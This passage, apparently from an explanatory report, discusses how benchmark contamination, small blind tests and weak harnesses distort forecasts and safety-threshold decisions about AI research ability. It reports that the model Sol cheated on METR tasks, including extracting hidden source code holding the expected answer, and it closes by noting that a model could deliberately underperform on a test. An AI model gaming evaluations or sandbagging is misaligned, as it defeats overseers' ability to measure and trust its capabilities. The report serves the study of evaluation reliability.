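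The current model then scores 30% on a blind test with the same kind of questions. The forecaster has no blind score for last year's model, so uses the published rate. The distance to 80% is now 2.23 units, and the forecast date for reaching it moves from nine months away to 21. The delay is exactly a year because the model's blind score today equals the published score of a year ago.

The borrowed rate is right only if contamination and tuning shifted both models' scores by the same amount in log-odds. The tester can check this by running last year's model on the blind questions, and the result matters a great deal.

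| Evidence used | Score a year ago | Score now | Time until 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published scores | 30% | 60% | 9 months |
| Blind score, with the published rate | not measured | 30% | 21 months |
| Blind scores for both models | 20% | 30% | 50 months |
| Blind scores for both models | 10% | 30% | 20 months |

If last year's model scores 20% on the blind test, much of the published improvement came from growing familiarity with the test, and the forecast date moves years later. If it scores 10%, the real rate of improvement was slightly faster than the published one. The blind test lowers the estimate of current capability in both cases, but forecasters need last year's model's score to estimate the rate.

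Blind tests are usually short, which also widens the range of plausible dates. If the model solved 15 of 50 questions, the Wilson interval for its score is 19–44%. Even with the rate fixed at its published value, that interval puts the date anywhere from 16 to 27 months away. Uncertainty about the rate, the answer key and the harness would widen the range further, so the forecaster should report a range instead of a single date.

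A forecaster may also correct for inflated scores twice. If they picked the 80% threshold after seeing what models with various published scores could do in practice, it already allows for inflation, and a model with a published score of 80% might score only 50% blind. Replacing the starting point with a blind score but keeping the 80% threshold would then make the forecast date much too late. If the threshold is instead a blind score of 50%, the line in this example reaches it in about eight months, close to the original forecast.

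A planner may not need a predicted date. Sarma and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which observations should trigger a reassessment, such as agents completing software projects that last several weeks, or AI systems automating more than half of AI research. They also warn that annual reviews would be too slow if major changes come in the late 2020s. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 went from near zero to saturation between two such reviews.

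### Safety thresholds

AI companies use tests of research ability to decide whether a new model needs stricter safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, has "High" and "Critical" thresholds for AI self-improvement. Companies usually reason that a model that could automate AI research would do well on the test, so a model that does badly can't automate AI research.

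The strength of that argument depends on how often a capable model would fail the test. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance before testing that a model has crossed a threshold, and that models below the threshold always score low. If good testing would miss a capable model only 5% of the time, a low score reduces the chance from 10% to about 0.6%. If a poor harness would miss it half the time, the chance falls only to about 5%.

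Even competent testers can underestimate a model, as happened with GPT-5.6 Sol. Changing two settings nearly tripled its score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, with no change to the model itself. No important decision depended on those games, but someone who used the first score to rule out a dangerous skill would have underestimated the model badly. A developer can reduce this risk by testing with its best product harness, raising the computing budget until the score stops improving, and letting an outside group try to beat the result.

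Outside tests can also be hard to interpret. METR tried to measure Sol's time horizon. This is how long a task takes a human when the model succeeds at it half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating.

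| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

It makes sense to score a cheating attempt as a failure, since the model did not do the task. But it is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Discarding cheating attempts avoids assuming that it couldn't, but leaves no data on several of the longest tasks, which matter most for judging research ability. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

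METR still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research and was below the Critical threshold. It based this on the general trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so the independent judgment relied partly on the developer's evidence. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR's judgment of Sol is probably correct, given how Sol did on complete research projects, but the time-horizon test contributed little to it.

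A developer can also limit its claims to what its tests support. According to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on Google's 217-page report, the company's safety assessment could not rule out that the model had reached various thresholds. Thezvi also complains that the report gave no way to interpret many of its scores. A safety case based on a low score should at least state what score the testers would expect from a dangerous model, how they know, and how hard they tried to raise the tested model's score.

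Even with good elicitation, a low score does not prove that a model lacks the ability, because the model could have deliberately done badly on the test.
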